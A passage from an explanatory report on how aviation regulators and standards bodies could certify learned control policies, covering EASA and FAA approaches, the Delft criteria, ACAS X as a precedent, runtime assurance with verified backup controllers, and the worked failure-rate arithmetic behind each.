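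Two other ideas in the draft could help applicants. Systems could collect real data in "shadow operations", and a system shown to make flying safer overall could have its assurance level lowered by one, except where failure would be catastrophic. EASA is stricter for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if developers trained them offline by supervised learning. It writes special conditions for each early project.

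### The United States: one application at a time

The FAA starts with real applications and expects general standards to follow. An applicant proposes a way to show that a particular system complies with existing rules, and the FAA records what it accepts in an issue paper.

Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function because it is low-risk, since it is at level D and the pilot makes every decision. The company described the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can certify a neural network. However, one of them works for Collins, and this network is much easier to certify than a control policy. Engineers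 can compare its answers with those of the slower conventional algorithm it replaces.

The FAA has also listed six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Some of these are poorly suited to control policies. Precision means how closely an output matches the expected output in the data, but assessors have to judge a controller over whole runs, for example by its safety margins. High sensitivity can also be harmless. If a tree is straight ahead of a drone, moving the tree one centimetre may make the drone pass on the right instead of the left, and both routes may be safe.

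### The joint standard

A joint committee of SAE International, the American engineering body, and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that both regulators could accept. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026 at the time. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to the reference list of *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026).

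The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two levels where failure could kill people. EUROCAE's separate analysis for reinforcement learning will come even later.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about the standard's emphasis on how developers build a model rather than how the finished model performs. The concern is reasonable for reinforcement learning, because the same careful process can produce a good policy with one random seed and a bad one with another. But tests of the finished policy cannot rule out very rare failures, and only the development records show how many candidates failed before it. A safety case for a learned controller therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

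### Criteria written for reinforcement learning

The most specific proposal is *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), from Delft University of Technology. It sets requirements at four levels, based on the harm a failure could cause and how much authority the system has. An applicant must also meet the requirements of every lower level. The table shows three of the proposal's six areas.

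| Level and worst outcome | Training environment | Hazards | After a change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: minor | Applicant declares it a fair representation | Applicant declares that tests covered a fair number of cases | Applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C: major | Simulator proven to have "a good degree of similarity" | Extensive tests over the expected range of operations | Extensive tests again |
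| B: hazardous | Main uncertainties identified, tested and validated | Also safeguards against rare events | New certification after retraining |
| A: catastrophic | Real but safe environment, or a simulator of high fidelity, covering all uncertainties | Also worst cases, and safeguards that predict hazards | New certification after any change |

The other areas are the choice of algorithm, the match between the simulated and real machine, and the actions the policy takes. The criteria address problems that ordinary software standards don't cover. For example, they require applicants to examine communication delays and to prevent the policy from acting when the machine no longer responds as it did in training.

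Some of the requirements proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues are too vague for an assessor to apply. They give no number for "a good degree of similarity", and their six areas do not include the reward. At levels A and B, they restrict a neural policy to combinations of states and actions that developers have already tested. A quadrotor's state has 12 dimensions, and dividing each into only ten bands gives a trillion combinations. Developers would therefore have to accept combinations close to those they had tested, and justify how close is close enough. Ribeiro and colleagues call their proposal an initial framework and have not yet applied it to a system nearing completion.

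They are more optimistic about policies stored as tables. If a table lists the action for every state, developers can predict everything the policy will do. The closest precedent for certifying a computer-generated policy is a table of this kind.

### ACAS X as a precedent

MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS X for the FAA to replace TCAS, whose engineers had written its rules by hand. For ACAS X, engineers instead wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move during an encounter and assigned costs to near collisions and to instructions given to pilots. A computer then calculated the expected cost Q of each instruction a in each state s:

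$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

C is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. The calculation works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass, so the future costs are already available at each step.

In a hypothetical encounter between aircraft, the system is penalized 10,000 points for a near collision and 10 points for issuing an instruction. It can act 30 or 15 seconds before the aircraft pass. By 15 seconds, 96% of such encounters have become harmless and 4% have become dangerous. In a dangerous one, the chance of a near collision is 50% without an instruction and 2% with one. An instruction at 30 seconds reduces the chance of a near collision to 0.01%.

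| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| At 15 seconds, in danger: say nothing | 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 |
| At 15 seconds, in danger: instruct | 10 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 210 |
| At 30 seconds: wait | 0.04 × 210 = 8.4 |
| At 30 seconds: instruct | 10 + 0.0001 × 10,000 = 11 |

The table entry for 30 seconds is therefore "wait". If a late instruction left a 5% chance of a near collision instead of 2%, the expected cost of waiting would be 20.4 and the entry would change to "instruct". In flight, the system estimates the current state, allows for sensor uncertainty, looks up the costs and gives the instruction with the lowest expected cost.

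Engineers tested the table in many simulated encounters, adjusted the costs and recalculated it. Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search prototypes for near collisions. The FAA began flight tests in 2013. RTCA, the American aviation standards body, and EUROCAE published the standard for the airliner version in 2018 and the standard for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, in 2020.

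The safety case for ACAS X relied heavily on simulation because nobody could stage thousands of near collisions with real aircraft. But a neural control policy lacks several features that made this case persuasive. The ACAS X calculation finds the best table for its model, apart from small errors due to the spacing of the table's entries, and gives the same result every time. Engineers can therefore trace an odd instruction to the model, the cost function or the spacing. An odd instruction from a neural policy may instead result from a failure in training. Engineers can also list every table entry in which ACAS X tells a pilot to descend, but they can't do this for a neural policy because it has no table.

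ACAS X also has a narrower task than the drone's policy: it gives a small set of vertical instructions to a pilot, who flies the aircraft, while the policy sets the drone's motors many times a second. Engineers could compare ACAS X with TCAS, which had been in service for decades, and could base the simulated encounters on radar records. A new delivery drone may have neither a predecessor nor such records. Many manufacturers can also rely on the same evidence for ACAS X because its standard is published, whereas each private policy needs separate evidence.

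Neural versions of ACAS Xu show how much it helps to have a table to check a network's answers against. The original table took up too much memory, so researchers trained networks to imitate it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One concerns how the network scores "no conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These proofs cover every input in a stated range, which no finite set of tests can do. But they concern single outputs, and do not prove that two aircraft will stay apart over a whole encounter.

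### Runtime assurance

If developers cannot prove enough about the policy, they can limit the harm it can do. Runtime assurance does this by adding a monitor and a backup controller simple enough to verify. The monitor hands control to the backup when the policy is about to do something unsafe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) lists uses in spacecraft docking, aircraft taxiing and formation flight.

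The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. A common rule is to simulate the policy a short way ahead and switch if it reaches an unsafe state. Miller and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safety, because the backup may take over too late. Suppose the forest drone flies at 10 m/s towards a tree, the monitor simulates half a second ahead, and the backup brakes at 6 m/s². The monitor predicts no collision until the tree is 5 metres away, but the drone needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it hits the tree at 6.3 m/s with the verified backup in control.

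A sound rule switches to the backup before the drone leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe. With 0.1 seconds allowed for the switch and 0.25 metres for separation, the rule must switch when the drone is 9.6 metres from the tree. To prove this works, engineers have to establish the braking rate, the delay and the accuracy of the distance reading. They don't need to know anything about the policy's weights.

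The rule also blocks some safe behaviour. For example, it overrides a policy that would have swerved comfortably around the tree from 7 metres away. Miller and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train the switching rule, and in most of their simulated scenarios it let the untrusted controller fly significantly more of the time. Their safety guarantee applies to the best switching rule for their model, but training may not find that rule. A learned switching rule would also give the assessor a second learned policy to examine.

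A backup can greatly reduce what developers must show about the main policy. If the drone needs rescuing at most once per flight, its chance of violating the separation limit is

$$P_{\text{violation}} = P_{\text{rescue needed}} \times P_{\text{rescue fails}} + P_{\text{backup causes violation}}$$

Suppose the policy needs rescuing on one flight in 20 and one rescue in 100 fails. Failed rescues then occur on one flight in 2,000, which uses half of the permitted failure rate of one in 1,000. To support these two figures at 95% confidence, developers need 59 flights in which the policy never needs rescuing and 299 rescues in which the backup never fails. Without a backup, they would need 2,995 flights without a failure.

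The saving disappears if developers also have to test the last term, because showing that the backup causes a violation on at most one flight in 2,000 would take about 5,990 clean flights. Instead, they need to prove that braking to a hover cannot bring the drone closer to an obstacle than the limit allows, even when the monitor triggers it by mistake, so the backup has to be simple enough for a proof.

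Critics rightly object that the monitor, switching rule and backup then need the scrutiny that the policy would have received, because the safety of the whole system depends on them. But engineers can write requirements for a braking rule, trace them to its code and certify it under DO-178C. The objection is harder to answer when no simple backup exists. A drone can hover, but a large ship may need kilometres to stop, and 30 aircraft on crossing routes cannot all hold still.

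The monitor may also share the policy's weaknesses. If both use a lidar that misses thin branches, and the drone hits such a branch once in 500 flights, it exceeds its limit no matter how good the backup is. The air traffic case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, suggests showing the supervising controller the critic's estimate of future reward as a confidence signal. The critic learned from the same simulator as the policy, so it may signal high confidence in situations that the simulator got wrong. An independent check, such as a direct calculation of the distance between aircraft, would be a better safeguard.

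### How much should depend on simulation

One position is that simulation can be the main evidence for approval, with real tests used to confirm that the simulator is accurate. ACAS X shows that aviation authorities will accept such evidence when real tests would be too dangerous. Ribeiro and colleagues would allow a high-fidelity simulator as the training environment even at level A. They also point out that without a legal route into service, nobody can study in detail how real operations differ from simulated ones.

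The other position is that simulation should help set limits on a system's use, and that whether to relax them should then depend on evidence from monitored service. The FAA is closer to this position. It wants AI to enter aviation through narrow, low-risk functions, with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as test beds.

Monitored service works well for the forest drone. Suppose its makers start with 300 flights over empty forest. If the true violation rate is one in 100, ten times the allowed rate, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation before the drone flies near people. If the rate is one in 500, that chance is only 45%, so they would need more flights before relaxing the operating limits much.

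Rescues by the backup give an earlier warning than violations do because they are more common. If the simulator predicts three rescues in the first 300 flights and the real drone needs 12, the simulator is almost certainly wrong about something important, even if every rescue succeeded.

This kind of monitoring reveals much less for airliners. If the true rate of catastrophic failure is one in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit, a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year has only a 26% chance of having one in a given year. Passengers would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. A policy that could cause such a failure therefore needs a verified backup or a human with enough time to step in, and neither simulation nor a few years of service can replace that.

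For less critical systems, monitored service is the better basis for approval, because it can correct the simulator's errors. But temporary limits are easy to relax under commercial pressure, so the safety case should state in advance how many flights would justify a wider operating domain, and how many rescues or violations would ground the drone.
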